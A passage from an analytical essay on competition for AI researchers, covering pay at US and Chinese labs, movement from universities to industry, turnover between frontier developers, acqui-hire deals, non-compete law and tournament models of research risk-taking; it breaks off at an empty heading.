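Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, called the description of the offer "inaccurate and ridiculous" and said that any package's value depended on the stock going up, but he didn't give a correct figure. Tulloch joined Meta after all in October 2025. Thinking Machines confirmed that he was leaving, but nobody has published the terms Meta gave him. He reportedly left Meta again after about eleven months.

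Even if Meta had given Tulloch the disputed $1.5 billion package in October and paid it evenly over six years with every condition met, he would have earned about $230 million in eleven months. If his shares started to vest only after a full year, which is a common condition, he would have received no stock. So the $1.5 billion doesn't show what he earned, and it is weak evidence of what Meta was willing to pay, because it depended on a rise in Meta's share price that might never have happened.

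His refusal is more informative, although it has several possible explanations. He may have valued his stake in the start-up very highly, wanted to work with its team, or thought he had little chance of collecting the full amount.

### Pay in China

Pay for AI researchers in China also rises very steeply towards the top. Wallstreetcn's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂* republishes an investigation by the technology news site 36Kr that describes five tiers. Dollar figures assume 7 yuan to the dollar.

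| Group | Pay | In dollars | How many people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading researchers | Over 100 million yuan a year | Over $14 million | A few on each company's model team |
| Well-known senior staff | Over 10 million yuan a year | Over $1.4 million | 10 to 20 at each large company |
| Top new graduates | 5 million yuan a year or more | $700,000 or more | Dozens at each company |
| Ordinary researchers | 2–3 million yuan a year | $290,000–430,000 | The largest group |
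| Doctoral interns on core projects | Up to 5,000–6,000 yuan a day | $710–860 a day | Not given |

Most of these figures come from unnamed employees and recruiters. Recruiters earn more when people change jobs, so they have a reason to exaggerate demand. The packages also include more than cash. A doctoral candidate who joined ByteDance (the owner of TikTok) on 6 million yuan a year said the sum included bonuses, ByteDance options and "Doubao shares", a separate stock that ByteDance gives only to its AI staff. The tiers are therefore partly estimates of what private companies' shares will be worth.

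If these figures are roughly right, a leading researcher in China earns at least 33 times as much as an ordinary one, and top new graduates earn around twice as much as ordinary researchers with several years' experience. A researcher at a large company said that the least an ordinary researcher would accept had doubled in a year, from 1 million yuan to 2 million. The best-paid interns on core projects now earn 10,000 yuan in two days, which is what the average doctoral intern earned in a month two years ago. This comparison exaggerates the rise in intern pay because it sets a top rate against an average.

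American companies seem to pay several times more than Chinese ones at every level with available figures. OpenAI's average employee received $1.5 million in stock in 2025, more than three times an ordinary Chinese researcher's total pay. At the top level, Wired reported American offers averaging up to $75 million a year. The top Chinese tier starts at $14 million, although a few packages may be much larger.

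### Testing the three explanations

Parts of the Chinese market look like a designed tournament, in which the highest posts carry the biggest rewards. Tencent attracts well-known researchers by letting them lead a team, or even the whole model division, and recruiters tell OpenAI staff that they could run a business in China instead of being one of several hundred top researchers. But much of the evidence points the other way. Meta reportedly offered Pang more than Apple paid executives who ranked above him. Top graduates in China start on more than experienced researchers earn, before they have outperformed anyone at their new employer. ByteDance had to introduce new job grades with higher pay limits, partly because its researchers' pay no longer fitted the old ones, whereas in a tournament for promotion the grade would have determined the pay.

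The superstar effect better explains the top of the Chinese pay scale. One recruiter told 36Kr that only about 200 people in China could lead large-scale pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model. Their judgement is worth a lot because a full experiment on a large model can cost tens of millions of yuan or more in computing power. Aaron Sines of the AI recruitment firm Razoroo estimates that 1,000 people worldwide, or 2,000 at most, can both develop and release such models.

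However, the superstar effect doesn't explain why pay also rose so fast for interns and ordinary researchers, whose individual decisions affect far less of the final product. It also doesn't explain the fortunes of Anthropic's early administrative staff.

A bidding war explains more of these facts. ByteDance used to be the most generous employer in China. Tencent then began spending heavily on researchers, while start-ups such as Moonshot and DeepSeek raised large sums and could also bid more. Over roughly the same period, minimum pay for an ordinary researcher doubled. One person at a large AI company said the company was hiring from ByteDance post by post and could double the pay of anyone who moved. ByteDance lost nearly 70 key technical staff from its Seed model team in a year. It raised its spending on bonuses by 35 percent at the end of 2025 and later set a price at which AI staff could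 sell their Doubao shares back to it. New graduates use one company's offer to bargain with the next, and some employers have responded with signing bonuses that shrink each week the candidate waits.

36Kr also found unusually direct evidence that a company will pay to weaken a rival. An employee of one large company said that it had listed the ten most important people at a competitor and was trying to hire all of them. If any refused, it would encourage them to start their own companies and help them find investors. The company would get no work from these founders, so its aim must be largely to take them away from the competitor. ByteDance protects itself by keeping two similarly capable teams in some core fields, so that it still has one if a rival hires the other. The cost of poaching therefore includes paying a second team that ByteDance might not otherwise need.

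Bidding isn't a complete explanation either. The market for AI grew at the same time as the number of bidders, and a larger market could also have raised pay through the superstar effect. If a major bidder stopped hiring while AI sales kept growing, a fall in top pay would suggest that bidding had been raising it.

Neither explanation accounts for most of the wealth at Anthropic, because most of that wealth came from growth in the company's value after it granted the shares. A proper test would need data that no frontier developer publishes: each person's job, any competing offers, and the value of their stock when it was granted.

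## Who moves, who enters and what universities lose

The US Census Bureau has some of the pay and career data that frontier developers keep private. In *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026) matched academic authors to the Bureau's employment records and followed 42,000 AI researchers between 2001 and 2021. They defined AI researchers as people who had published more in AI or a closely related field than in any other. Their "industry" category covers every employer outside universities and business schools, so it includes hospitals and banks as well as Google.

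### From universities to industry

The share of these researchers working in industry rose from 48 percent in 2001 to 68 percent in 2019. The number of AI researchers in industry grew from about 7,500 in the first decade of the data to 18,000 in the second. Together, these figures imply that universities also had slightly more AI researchers, even as their share of a fast-growing field fell.

Pay at the top changed much more. An industry researcher at the threshold of the top 1 percent earned $595,000 in 2001 and $1.94 million in 2021, both in 2015 dollars. Pay for the equivalent university researcher rose from $301,000 to $392,000. The gap between them grew fivefold, from $294,000 to about $1.5 million, while the same gap among scientists in all fields grew by 75 percent. These earnings include vested shares and exercised options but not unexercised options or any later rise in share value,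 so the true gap was probably wider.

Industry pay began to rise sharply in the early 2010s, around the time AlexNet, a neural network, won an image-recognition contest by a large margin. The share of researchers leaving universities each year also rose, from 2.2 percent to 3.4 percent through the 2010s and into the early 2020s. Among those under 40, it rose from 4.4 percent in 2010 to 6.6 percent in 2021. About 70 percent of the researchers who left stayed in industry over the next five years.

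After 2017, when Google researchers published the transformer (the design behind today's language models), the share of young researchers moving to large, old companies each year rose from 2.6 to 3.8 percent. The share moving to all other companies stayed at 2.6 percent. Akcigit and colleagues conclude that talent is concentrating in established firms, but part of the rise may come from their definition, which requires a firm to be at least 20 years old. Google turned 20 in 2018 and would have moved into the established group that year. Meta, founded in 2004, was still in the other group when the data ended.

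This is roughly what the superstar effect predicts for a growing market. But companies also had far more chips and data than universities, which would have attracted researchers even without a raise. The records don't let us separate the effect of higher pay from that of chips and data.

Akcigit and colleagues compared researchers who left universities for industry with others of the same age and field who moved from one university to another. They used moves made between 2004 and 2018 and looked at the three years before and after each one. Relative to those who stayed in universities, researchers who went to industry published about 65 percent fewer papers a year, obtained 530 percent more patents and earned 63 percent more. (Among scientists in all fields, the gain in earnings was 23 percent.) The percentage increase in patents is so large because few academics patent anything. The chance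 of obtaining at least one patent in a year rose by only 6 percentage points, while the chance of publishing at least one paper fell by 30.

The comparison removes some bias because everyone in it was willing to change jobs and the two groups were on similar paths beforehand, but the academics who moved to industry are still not a random sample. Someone who is tired of writing papers, or has an invention to sell, is more likely to choose a company, so the same move might change a randomly chosen professor's work less. The results also come from a working paper that Akcigit and colleagues circulated before peer review. Most importantly, the records end in 2021, before ChatGPT and the current boom, so they don't include the enormous offers of 2025.

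### What leaves with a professor

The evidence for the years since then is limited to names and rough counts. The Chinese technology site IT168 cites a tally by *The Atlantic* showing that Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic hired more than 80 professors from American universities over the past few years, some of them from philosophy and economics. 新智元's *Anthropic CEO急了* (2026) lists several who joined Anthropic in 2026, including Jelani Nelson, who headed computer science at Berkeley, and the economists Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia and Chad Jones, who is on leave from Stanford.

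Losing even eighty professors matters because each also trained other people. If each would have supervised ten more doctoral students, universities lose the capacity to train 800 researchers unless they find equally good replacements. The companies need those graduates too, but no single company has much reason to leave a professor at a university, because its rivals could hire most of the students.

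How much knowledge the public loses depends on what companies publish. Industry's share of AI researchers rose by 20 percentage points between 2001 and 2019, but its share of AI papers rose by only about 5 points, from 27 to 32 percent. But one of those industry papers described the transformer, which Google's competitors then used to build their own models. A professor who moved to Google in 2016 might have published less but contributed more to open science.

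That defence is weaker now. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) describes a tougher internal review at DeepMind and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers. Since the lead on Epoch AI's index typically lasts about seven weeks, a six-month delay can remove most of a paper's value to a competitor. The fall in publishing that Akcigit and colleagues measured for 2004 to 2018 may therefore understate what the public loses when someone joins a frontier developer today.

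Universities also check others' claims by repeating experiments and testing models they have no stake in selling. That gets harder when the people with the right skills also work for the companies. The share of academic AI researchers with more than one job rose from 9.9 percent in 2001–2016 to 11.5 percent in 2017–2021, not counting most consulting, which is missing from the records.

Akcigit and colleagues don't claim that too many researchers have left universities. Supporting that claim would require knowing what they would have produced if they had stayed, which nobody has measured. Economists do have a general argument that a very large prize attracts too many people.

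### Why a large prize attracts too many entrants

Suppose people can spend a year either earning $200,000 in an ordinary job or trying to build a new product. Only the best version will sell. With n people trying, the best version is worth $10 million × n/(n + 1), so each extra person adds less to its value than the one before.

If everyone is equally able, each of n entrants has a 1/n chance of winning and can expect to earn $10 million/(n + 1). People keep entering until that amount falls to $200,000, at 49 entrants. The winning product is then worth $9.8 million, but the entrants have given up other work worth the same amount, so society gains nothing. With only six entrants, the product would be worth about $8.6 million and cost $1.2 million in other work, for a gain of $7.4 million.

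Frank and Cook argue that winner-take-all markets draw too many contestants because each person weighs their own odds of winning and ignores the effect on everyone else's. In an example with 48 contestants already competing, a 49th adds about $4,000 to the value of the winning product but expects to earn $200,000. Nearly all of that expected gain comes from reducing the other 48 contestants' chances of winning.

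Nobody in this example is mistaken. If each person instead believes their chance is twice what it really is, 99 people enter, and together they give up $19.8 million to create a product worth $9.9 million.

Camerer and Lovallo (1999), in *Overconfidence and Excess Entry*, tested whether people make that mistake. In each round of their experiment, players decided separately whether to enter a market with room for a fixed number of winners. The top-ranked entrants divided $50, and every other entrant lost $10. The ranks were random in some rounds and depended on a quiz or puzzles in others. More players entered when skill decided the ranks, and they earned less as a group. They predicted the number of entrants fairly well, so they had not simply overlooked the competition. Many seem to have expected that entrants would lose money overall but that they themselves would not.

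Players entered even more eagerly when they knew from the recruitment notice that skill would matter. People who were good at quizzes had volunteered, and they forgot that the others had volunteered for the same reason. Camerer and Lovallo call this reference group neglect. It seems a real danger in frontier AI, where someone who was the best student in every class competes with hundreds of others who were too.

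Overconfidence may not be the cause. Grieco and Hogarth found that people prefer an uncertain bet when it depends on something they feel competent at, even if they don't overrate their chances. But Grieco and Hogarth also observed reference group neglect, the failure to allow for how skilled the other entrants are. And the players in all these experiments risked a few dollars in an afternoon, so the results are only rough guides to how people act when they risk several years of a career.

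Evidence from AI itself is ambiguous. SignalFire (2026), a venture capital firm that tracks careers, found that 2025 graduates of the top American computer science programmes were twice as likely to call themselves founders as the class of 2022. A huge prize could have attracted them, but large technology companies had also cut entry-level hiring by about 65 percent since 2019, so many graduates had less to give up. In the example, cutting the ordinary wage from $200,000 to $100,000 would raise the number of entrants from 49 to 99, even if confidence and the prize stayed the same. SignalFire also doesn't separate AI companies from others.

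The usual reply to Frank and Cook is that even failed entrants learn skills, try ideas that others can then avoid, and train people who later work elsewhere. This is true of AI, where rivals often hire the staff of struggling start-ups.

The reply works only to the extent that other people benefit from what entrants learn. If failure leaves entrants with skills that raise their own later pay, they already count this when deciding whether to enter, so even more of them enter. But they ignore the value of knowledge that spreads to other people. To justify all 49 entrants in the example, each would have to create about $196,000 worth of knowledge for others, nearly as much as they would have produced in the ordinary job. Some AI researchers surely do, but people who repeat experiments that a competitor has already run are less likely to, and secrecy between companies makes such repetition more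 common.

### Turnover between frontier developers

Several firms use LinkedIn profiles and other public information to estimate how often people leave frontier developers, and the results depend heavily on what they measure. SignalFire (2025) counted how many employees hired at least two years earlier had stayed for two years. The research firm Zeki Data, whose figures Nolan reports, divided the number of research and advanced-engineering hires by the number of departures.

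| Measure | Source | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stayed for two years | SignalFire | 80% | 67% | 78% | 64% |
| Hires per departure | Nolan | 22 | 5.7 | About 2 | 3 |

The hiring ratios are for 2025, except DeepMind's, which is for the third quarter of 2026. In the second quarter of 2023, DeepMind hired about 12 people for each one who left.

A high ratio of hires to departures can reflect fast growth as much as loyal staff. If two companies with 100 employees each lose ten in a year, one that doubles in size has hired 110 people and has a ratio of 11, while one that stays the same size has a ratio of 1. Zeki puts average annual growth since 2022 at 152 percent for Anthropic and 97 percent for OpenAI. If both grew at those rates in 2025, about 7 people left Anthropic for every 100 who were there at the start of the year, and about 21 left OpenAI.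 Anthropic still retains staff much better, but the difference is smaller than the one between the raw ratios.

Estimates of Meta's ratio of hires to departures differ. Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) reported SignalFire data in which two engineers joined for each one who left. Zeki's ratio for 2025 is three to one, while People in AI counted slightly more research scientists leaving Meta than joining in the year to August 2026. The estimates cover different jobs and periods, so all three could be right. If they are, Meta lost its advantage within a year. According to the Huxiu commentary, People in AI estimates that about 19 percent of Meta's research scientists leave each year. That is the highest rate among the four developers compared, and about twice the 9 percent that SignalFire gives for engineers at large American technology companies.

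The Anthropic figures from People in AI look less reliable. It estimates that Anthropic's research staff grew by about 150 percent in a year and that nearly three quarters of its researchers had joined within that year. A team of 100 would then have grown to 250, with about 185 new researchers and only 65 of the original 100. Losing a third of the team in a year doesn't fit Zeki's ratio of 22 or SignalFire's retention rate. Perhaps some of the "new" researchers were existing employees who had changed their job titles.

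Many of those who leave go straight to a rival. Of the researchers and engineers who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25 percent went to Anthropic, 21 percent to Meta and 14 percent to OpenAI. IT168 cites a SignalFire finding that OpenAI's engineers were eight times as likely to join Anthropic as Anthropic's were to join OpenAI. But Google is the largest source of staff for both companies and Meta the second largest, according to The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter for software engineers.

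Current and former DeepMind staff told Nolan that people left for cash offers and shares in companies about to go public, but also out of frustration at Google's place in the race. If researchers prefer to work for the likely winner, a company with a small lead will attract better people and may extend that lead. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) adds that one or two important hires can attract more, and a prominent departure can prompt others. In June 2026, John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure system AlphaFold, left DeepMind for Anthropic, and two of his AlphaFold colleagues soon followed.

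People also leave large companies to start new ones, which works against concentration. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, founded Ineffable Intelligence, which raised $1.1 billion in its first funding round. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left in August with three colleagues to start Discovery Loop. But start-ups also lose people to large companies. By April 2026, Meta had hired five founding members of Thinking Machines, according to Invezz's *Inside the great AI talent war draining startups, powering Big Tech's ambitions* (2026).

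Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reports that some researchers fear AI will soon automate much of their work and end their bargaining power. This gives them another reason to move now. Someone who expects to be in demand for only three more years will care less about a long career with one employer and more about the next offer.

### Hiring a team without buying its company

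A company that wants a start-up's researchers can buy the whole start-up, which is called an acqui-hire. Since 2024, large companies have often instead offered jobs to the founders and most important staff, and paid the start-up for a non-exclusive licence to its technology. The start-up continues to exist without them.

The Huxiu commentary lists several such deals:

| Buyer | Start-up | Reported price |
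|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Inflection | $650 million, including $30 million for a promise not to sue |
| Amazon | Adept | About $330 million |
| Google | Character.AI | $2.7 billion |
| Google | Windsurf | About $2.4 billion |
| Meta | Scale AI | About $14.9 billion, for 49 percent of the shares |
| Nvidia | Groq | $20 billion |

These deals add up to about $41 billion, but that total is a poor measure of what companies pay for people. Meta and Nvidia account for 85 percent of it, and Meta also got nearly half of Scale AI, and Nvidia also got the right to use Groq's chip designs.

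According to the commentary, buyers like this arrangement because it avoids the review American law requires before a large merger, and none of the deals went through that review in full. A normal merger can take months to clear, which is a long time in this race. The Federal Trade Commission said in January 2026 that it would examine such deals, and the Justice Department opened an investigation into Nvidia's agreement with Groq. By early November neither had announced a result. If regulators treat these deals as mergers, buying a team will become slower and riskier, and companies will probably go back to hiring people one at a time.

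Buying a team doesn't guarantee that its members will stay. Noam Shazeer, who co-wrote the transformer paper, returned to Google through the Character.AI deal and left for OpenAI about two years later, in June 2026.

### How California law spreads knowledge

A non-compete agreement bars an employee from working for a rival for some time after leaving. California has refused to enforce most of these agreements since 1872. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters there, so a researcher can leave one of them and start at another within days.

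A researcher who changes employers may not take documents or reveal trade secrets but may use general skill and experience. In practice, trade secrets are hard to separate from that experience. Someone who knows that a training method failed at OpenAI can argue for trying something else without telling a new employer about the failure, and it would be hard to prove in court that the argument came from a secret.

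Elsewhere, non-competes can keep researchers from joining a rival until much of what they know is out of date. Google DeepMind, which is based in London, reportedly holds some researchers to non-competes of six to 12 months (Fortune, 2025), and the industry may release several generations of models in that time.

Free movement of staff between companies shortens leads. It also makes being first less valuable, since the winner can't keep its methods to itself for long, and it raises pay, because employers can keep people only by outbidding rivals or offering shares that vest slowly. Each company might like to stop its own staff from joining rivals while still hiring from them. California doesn't let any company restrict its staff this way, which may be why a newcomer such as Anthropic could catch up so fast.

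It is uncertain how much of this is due to the law. *Job-Hopping in Silicon Valley* (Fallick, Fleischman and Rebitzer, 2006) found that computer-industry workers changed employers more often in California than in other states, as one would expect if non-competes hold people back. But it found no such difference in other industries, although the law covers those too. AI companies can also respond by telling each employee less, which slows both the spread of knowledge and their own research.

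Companies can still sue over secrets. Apple is suing OpenAI, where more than 400 former Apple employees work. Axios reports that Apple alleges OpenAI used Apple's internal codenames to draw confidential information out of job candidates. If Apple wins, employers may be more careful about what they ask in interviews, but they could still hire the same people.

### Long hours as a contest

A company choosing whom to promote can't directly observe who will keep working hard afterwards, so it may treat long hours as a sign of commitment. Suppose committed employees would happily work 60 hours a week and the rest would prefer 45. If the company promotes people who work 60, some of the others will work 60 as well, and the committed ones may have to work 70 to stand out. Everyone would be better off if they all worked ten hours less, because their ranking would stay the same. But anyone who cut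 their hours alone would look less committed.

Landers, Rebitzer and Taylor (1996), in *Rat Race Redux*, found signs of this at two large American law firms. The partners shared the profits, so each had reason to keep out colleagues who might slack off. Willingness to work long hours counted heavily in promotion. Most junior lawyers said they would rather take their next raise as shorter hours than as money, yet they kept working long hours.

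Like law firms, AI companies have a few senior positions with much larger rewards, and their employees' output is hard to measure. Managers may also care about commitment to the company's mission, which is even harder to observe. 新智元 repeats an unverified story about an applicant who deleted old posts supporting open-source AI, rehearsed the opposite view for a culture interview, and got a job paying $1 million a year. Long hours are a more useful signal of commitment than opinions because they are harder to fake, but they are also more wasteful.

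There are no good data on working hours at AI companies, because no frontier developer publishes any. In February 2025 the *New York Times* reported on a memo in which Google co-founder Sergey Brin told Gemini staff that 60 hours a week was the most productive amount. In October the *Wall Street Journal* described leading researchers who worked 80 to 100 hours a week, though journalists are more likely to write about a researcher who works 100 hours than one who works 45. Ramp, a corporate card company, found that San Francisco companies bought more restaurant meals on Saturdays in 2025 than in earlier years. That suggests more weekend work, but the data cover every kind of business in the city.

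Even reliable figures on working hours wouldn't show that the hours were a signal. Researchers may work long weeks because they enjoy it, because they own shares, or because an experiment finishes at midnight and expensive chips will sit idle until someone starts the next one. Anthropic's stock market listing could help show which motives matter, because hundreds of its employees are now rich enough that they never need another promotion. If they start going home at six while junior colleagues stay until midnight, ambition and signalling probably explain much of the overtime, but if they stay late too, they probably care about the work or about winning.

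## Why competitors for a single prize choose riskier research

A contestant that cannot work any harder may still improve its chance of winning by choosing a project with a less predictable result. "Risk" here means how widely a project's possible results range, from useless to brilliant, not danger to the public.

In an ordinary market, a company with a slightly worse product than its rival sells slightly less, and one with a terrible product sells almost nothing. When only first place pays, the slightly worse product and the terrible one both earn nothing. A company that will probably lose anyway can therefore risk a worse failure for a better chance of an outstanding success.

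### How a wider spread changes the odds

Suppose a leader's next model will score exactly 100 on some measure of quality, while a laggard's score follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, with an average of 98. The standard deviation measures how widely the laggard's possible scores spread, and about two thirds of them fall within one standard deviation of the average.

If a laggard needs a score of 100 to win and its results are normally distributed around 98 with a standard deviation of 1, it wins 2.3 percent of the time. If it switches to a project with the same average but a standard deviation of 3, it wins 25 percent of the time, because 100 is now only two thirds of a standard deviation above its average. Its chance of scoring below 95 also rises, from 0.1 percent to 16 percent, but when there is only one prize, losing by five points is no worse for the laggard than losing by one.

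The laggard should take this gamble even if it lowers the average score. With a standard deviation of 3, the average could fall from 98 to 94 before the chance of winning dropped back to 2.3 percent. In *Scoring Strategies for the Underdog*, Skinner (2011) works out the same trade-off for sport, where a weaker team must decide how many points to give up on average to make its score more variable. The leader wants a less variable score. If it is two points ahead on average of a rival with a fixed score, it wins 98 percent of the time with a standard deviation of 1, but only 75 percent with 3.

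Equal contestants also have a reason to gamble if there are more than two of them. Suppose five companies all average 100 with a standard deviation of 1, so each wins 20 percent of the time. One of them then switches to a riskier project with the same average, and the others don't:

| Standard deviation of the gambler's result | Its chance of winning |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 2 | 31% |
| 3 | 37% |
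| 10 | 46% |

As the riskier company's results vary more, its chance of winning approaches 50 percent but never passes it. When its results vary enormously, its four rivals' results are all close to the average by comparison, so it beats all four with a good result and loses to all four with a bad one. If all five companies switch to a standard deviation of 3, each has a 20 percent chance again.

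### Gambling behind and playing safe in front

Cabral and Anderson (2004), in *Go For Broke or Play it Safe?*, model a long contest in which two players continually earn more the further ahead they are. The players' choices affect how much the lead fluctuates, but not its average direction. Patient players play safe when they are far enough ahead and take risks when they are far enough behind. Under a further condition, both take risks when neither is far ahead, and one soon becomes dominant.

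On this account, Anthropic and OpenAI might both be taking large technical risks now because they are nearly tied, and whichever took a clear lead would become more careful.

The choice of risk also helps explain why AI companies that are behind keep investing, even though a company that falls far behind in the race Harris and Vickers studied does best to save its money. Suppose first place is worth $100 billion and staying in the race costs $10 billion. With the safe project above, the laggard's chance of winning is worth only $2.3 billion, so it should leave. Switching to the risky project raises that value to $25 billion, which is enough to justify staying.

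### When a company takes more risk than society wants

In *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, Dasgupta and Maskin (1987) compare the projects that competing companies choose with those that would be best for society. They assume that society benefits only from the best result, since nobody needs the second-best way to make something, and that the winner collects that result's full value.

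In their example, two companies can each choose a project whose result is equally likely to fall anywhere between 4 and 5. Call these billions of dollars. The better of the two results is then worth $4.67 billion on average, and each company can expect half of that, or $2.33 billion. Now the first company switches to a project whose result is equally likely to fall anywhere between 3 and 6. The average is still 4.5, and each company still wins half the time, but the expected values change:

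| | Both choose 4 to 5 | First company chooses 3 to 6 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First company | $2.33 billion | $2.61 billion | +$278 million |
| Second company | $2.33 billion | $2.28 billion | −$56 million |
| Best result | $4.67 billion | $4.89 billion | +$222 million |

The second company now loses some contests in which its own result is excellent and wins some in which its result is poor. The wins it loses are worth more than the ones it gains, so part of the first company's gain is money its rival loses. If the riskier project costs an extra $250 million, the first company still makes a net gain of $28 million, while the two companies together lose $28 million.

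The result holds in a large class of cases, but not all. Dasgupta and Maskin's proof requires that very good results not become rare too quickly towards the top of the range. De Meza and Klette (1986), in *Is the market biased against risky R&D?*, found that when invention dates in a patent race are spread evenly around their average, companies never take less risk than society would want and may take more. Bhattacharya and Mookherjee (1986), in *Portfolio Choice in Research and Development*, found that the difference between what companies choose and what is best for society depends on whether the distribution of discovery dates is skewed and on how much the people involved dislike risk. A founder who is very afraid of failure might choose a project that is too safe, even when the prize is huge.

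### Choosing the same project as a rival

Two companies can each take a large risk and still succeed or fail together if both back the same idea. *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect* (Cabral, 2000) models two companies with fixed budgets that each choose between two research paths. If both take the same path, either both advance one step or neither does. The gap between them then cannot change, which the leader would like. If they take different paths, they succeed or fail independently.

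Suppose path A works 60 percent of the time and path B works 50 percent. If both companies take A, the laggard never gets closer. If the laggard takes B while the leader takes A, there is a 20 percent chance that only the laggard advances and a 30 percent chance that only the leader does. The laggard falls further behind on average, but it gains a chance to catch up.

The leader would rather copy the laggard, just as the leading boat in a two-boat race stays between its rival and the wind. Since neither company knows which path the other will choose, each has some chance of taking either one. The leader takes the better path more often, so its lead tends to grow. But if A is far better than B, both companies take A. For example, if A has a 60 percent chance of success and B has a 10 percent chance, a laggard on B would have only a 4 percent chance of gaining a step on the leader and a 54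 percent chance of losing one. Cabral warns that the strategy becomes much more complicated with more than two contestants.

Dasgupta and Maskin conclude more generally that competitors choose projects that are too similar. Suppose two companies each have a 50 percent chance of making a discovery worth $1 billion, and they split the money if both succeed. If both back the same idea, each can expect $250 million. If one switches to an unrelated idea with the same odds, each can expect $375 million, because the chance that at least one succeeds rises from 50 to 75 percent. The switch raises their combined expected winnings by $250 million, but the company that switches gets only half of that. If the unrelated idea costs $200 million more to pursue, neither company will switch, even though the combined gain would exceed the extra cost.

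This conclusion depends on the details of the model, since Bhattacharya and Mookherjee found that neither companies nor society prefers similar or different projects for their own sake. More competition may also reduce the problem. In the model in *The road not taken* (Letina, 2016), fiercer competition leads companies to develop a wider variety of projects and duplicate less of one another's work, while a merger reduces both variety and duplication.

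### Risk in place of effort

Lazear and Rosen treated luck as something workers could not control. In *Tournament Rewards and Risk Taking*, Hvide (2002) lets contestants choose how much their results vary as well as how hard they work, and finds that they take too much risk and put in too little effort.

The widget makers described earlier show why. When luck varied twice as widely, an extra widget was worth only half as much to each of them. If both switch to a less reliable technique, each still has an even chance of winning the prize but can work less hard, so the employer gets fewer widgets for the same wages.

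Two researchers competing for a promotion could both choose long shots, which would make it hard for their manager to judge from the outcome who had worked harder. Hvide proposes giving the highest prize to whoever has the most moderate result, and he thinks this could help explain why some workplaces seem to encourage mediocrity. The rule would be odd for an AI company, because it would deny the prize to anyone who made a breakthrough.

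Overconfidence can weaken the incentive to take risks. *Risk taking and effort provision in tournaments with overconfident players* (2025) shows that contestants who overrate their ability may take less risk than rational ones, because they believe they are the favourite and a favourite wants luck to matter less. A company convinced it has the world's best researchers might therefore prefer a conventional research plan.

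### Fund managers who are losing at midsummer

Mutual funds are a good test case because managers can change their funds' risk at any time and outsiders can measure it. *Strategic Mutual Fund Tournaments* (2024) reports that new money tends to flow to the fund with the best relative performance over the calendar year. A manager who is behind in July therefore has much to gain from a risky bet that succeeds by December.

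Brown, Harlow and Starks (1996), in *Of Tournaments and Temptations*, compared 334 growth funds and found that those losing at mid-year increased the volatility of their returns more in the following months than those winning. They write in *strategy+business* that they treated each year from 1980 to 1991 as a separate tournament. They add that a manager who is ahead may cut risk to lock in the lead, and that a manager who is behind will take only so much risk, because terrible losses could get the manager fired.

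Busse (2001), in *Another Look at Mutual Fund Tournaments*, later repeated the test using daily returns, which measure volatility much more precisely than monthly returns, and the effect disappeared. Schwarz (2012), in *Mutual Fund Tournaments*, identified another flaw. Ranking funds by their returns in the first half of the year also partly sorts them by how much risk they took in those months. A fund that took unusually little risk in the first half will tend to look riskier in the second because its risk returns to normal. After correcting for this, Schwarz found that managers who were behind did increase their risk.

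The effect is probably real, but researchers argued for 16 years before they could separate it from quirks in the data, even with hundreds of funds to study and a clear deadline every December. It will be far harder to detect in AI, which has a handful of companies and no agreed finish line.

### Experiments on prizes and research risk

Laboratory experiments avoid some of these problems because the experimenter sets the prizes. Schedlinsky, Sommer and Wöhrmann (2016), in *Risk-taking in tournaments*, varied the share of contestants who won something, and people took more risk when fewer could win. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, summarise a wider group of experiments, including work by Nieken and Sliwka and by Eriksen and Kvaløy, and report that people often take greater risks when doing so helps them against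 rivals, when they are unlikely to win, and when the contest is closer to winner-take-all. But the effect varies with the rules, a person's standing and whether they won or lost before.

Graff Zivin and Lyons (2021), in *The Effects of Prize Structures on Innovative Performance*, came closer to real research. They ran a 54-hour software contest with the Mexican office of Thermo Fisher, a biotechnology company. The 184 entrants, about half of them in 39 teams, had to design a way for small clinics and laboratories in Mexico to get access to good medical equipment. Graff Zivin and Lyons randomly assigned entrants to one of two versions of the contest, each with $15,000 in prizes. In one, the best entry won all the money, and in the other, the top ten shared it, with $6,000 for first place and $600 for each place from fifth to tenth.

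| | One prize | Ten prizes | Probability of a difference this large by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share who submitted an entry | 33% | 30% | 71% |
| Overall ranking by judges | 2.74 | 2.43 | 23% |
| Novelty ranking by judges | 3.21 | 2.61 | 4% |

Judges found the entries in the single-prize contest clearly more novel than those in the contest with shared prizes, and the risk of getting nothing did not reduce the number of entries. Most contestants said they preferred shared prizes, including the winner of the $15,000 prize.

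This is the best evidence that a single prize changes what kind of work people do, but it rests on only 42 entries. The judges scored five qualities and only novelty differed significantly, although it was also the only one for which Graff Zivin and Lyons had made a clear prediction in advance. A novel entry also isn't necessarily a risky one. If contestants for the single prize had taken bigger risks, their rankings should have been more spread out, with more near the top and bottom. The standard errors suggest that they were, if anything, slightly less spread out.

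Carson, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2020) found in *The Risk of Caution* that people can ignore the incentive to take risks. They asked 191 business and finance students to choose among imaginary research projects, each with scores from seven reviewers. A computer drew each project's value at random, with more variation if the reviewers had disagreed more. The top tenth of students won $100 and the top quarter at least $25. When two projects had the same average score, the one with more disagreement was therefore always the better choice, but the students chose the safer one 75 percent of the time.

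The students became even more cautious when the experimenters showed them the variance of each project's scores, and most accepted a lower average to avoid a more variable project. They were most cautious when their budgets were small. Students who were more willing to take risks chose better. The stakes were tiny, and some students may have taken disagreement among reviewers as a warning sign despite the instructions. But the students had several years' work experience and training in how to assess risk, and many will go on to manage research or investments.

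If managers at AI companies behave the same way, the size of the prize may matter less than who is in charge. A founder who likes risk and holds a majority of the votes can back a long shot that a committee would reject.

### Technical bets at AI companies

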